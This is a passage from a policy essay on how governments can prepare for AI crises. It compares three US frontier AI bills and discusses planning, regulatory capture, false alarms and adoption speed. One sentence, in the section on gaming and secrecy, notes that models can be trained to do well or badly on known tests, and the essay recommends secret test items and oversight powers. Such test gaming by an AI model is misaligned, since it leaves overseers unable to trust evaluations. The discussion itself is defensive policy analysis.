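These results are very preliminary. The researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each capability, and they say they consider the rankings tentative. A full exercise would take thousands of expert judgments. The method also identifies what a government should be able to do but not when it should fund it, so it needs to be paired with a trigger for funding.

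Its easiest recommendation to carry out doesn't depend on the ratings. A government can name a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis now, and check that officials know whom to call at AI developers, cloud companies and allied regulators. In the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, officials made these contacts after each crisis had started.

Plans, like thresholds, can become outdated. The American scenarios from the mid-2000s still shaped official lists long after the threats had changed, so a plan needs a revision date.

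### Measures worth having in any case

Some preparations are useful whether or not AI progress continues, such as repairing old software, staffing CISA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for new diseases. Hackers and epidemics were threats before language models existed, so a wrong forecast would waste little of this spending.

Such measures are rarely decisive. In the capability-planning pilot, mobilising institutions ranked near the top when the researchers counted everything that would help without doing much harm. When they counted only measures that could stop a crisis by themselves, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while the power to contain a model already in use qualified in 32 per cent. Broad preparation therefore can't replace emergency powers. These measures also have the same political weakness as flood barriers.

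### The three bills in December 2026

Hashim and colleagues compare three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress have put forward, though the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
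| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, tested before internal or external use |
| Limits on the growth of abilities | No | No | Yes, if CAISI requires them |

MONITOR would write into law roughly what the Trump administration already does informally. A licence requirement makes prohibition the default, so companies have a strong reason to press for quick decisions. But if it applied only at release, it would do little about models that companies use internally.

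SAFE goes furthest. It would let CAISI require a company to state a limit on how fast its models' abilities, or the computing and other inputs behind them, may grow, and to keep to it. CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI development. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology warned about a different blueprint that the hardest part is turning liability from a principle into a workable standard. SAFE's drafters will have to solve the same problem.

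SAFE's emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of its other provisions would wait 18 months. In that time, task lengths would grow 32-fold at METR's rate and 5-fold even at the slowest rate in the earlier table. Part of the wait is sensible, since the EU set dates for its high-risk rules before the standards existed and then had to move them. But reporting duties don't need new technical standards. California's SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, and SAFE could start its reporting rules as quickly and keep the 18-month wait for its testing standards.

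FRONTIER is the least demanding of the three bills, and the politics around it have moved fast. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original with Trahan on 23 July, seven weeks after the Great American AI Act appeared as a discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That version of FRONTIER would have required incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly GAO check on auditors' independence, and it would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the Great American AI Act draft the best federal framework yet but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful overall. None of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws, though Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER.

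That concession may make a law better but harder to pass, because the industry most wanted uniform rules from Congress. SAFE has one Republican backer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, and its sponsors are still collecting comments on the text. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of them had reached the House floor as of September. Members can evidently draft a bill in weeks, and the delay comes afterwards. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

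### Gaming, capture, false alarms and secrecy

A company can train a model to do well, or badly, on a known test, and any fixed number goes out of date, including the EU's computing threshold. Governments therefore have good reason to keep test questions secret, as NIST did with its photographs of faces, and to use several measures with a date for reviewing them. Letting officials act on a dangerous model that falls below the threshold also helps. These steps don't make a threshold accurate, but without one, officials would have to argue from scratch about every model.

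Capture is harder to prevent because testers need the companies' cooperation and may want to work for them. Private auditors usually depend on fees from the firms they audit. SAFE's embedded government evaluators would avoid that problem, but could come to share the outlook of the people they work beside. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long each may stay at one site. CAISI could copy that rule, though rotating evaluators would take far more staff.

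False alarms matter most when the response is expensive. In the earlier calculation, preparation that cost 3 cut the damage by 30 if the danger was real, so it would break even if only one warning in ten were right. Stopping a model costs much more and needs much better evidence. A trigger should therefore set off inexpensive steps first, such as closer testing and warnings to infrastructure operators. Even then, repeated false alarms make people less likely to respond, as happens with tornado warnings, so officials should publish how often their warnings turn out to be right.

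Some secrecy about hacking tests is unavoidable, but it needn't cover legal powers, responsible officials or crisis scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues built their scenarios from published sources, so governments could share them with allies without requiring security clearances.

### How fast people and organisations change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reject the premise that policy must keep up with AI capabilities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, governments have much more time to act than METR's curve suggests.

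For most uses of AI, governments probably have more time to write rules than one would expect from a chart of test scores. A hospital that wants AI to read its scans must buy it, test it, train its staff and settle who is liable, and those steps take time even if a measure of AI capability doubles every 3.6 months. While governments write rules on uses such as hiring software or school essays, they can learn from early adopters.

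The argument is weaker for attacks. A small criminal group can start using a new model the day it comes out because it has no procurement rules to follow or staff to train, and breaking into a computer is a task whose result can be checked. The defenders are slower. If a hospital needs a year to replace its old systems, the same slowness that delays AI's benefits also uses up the buffer, so the hospital has to start sooner. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, so on that point they and Toner want governments to do much the same work.
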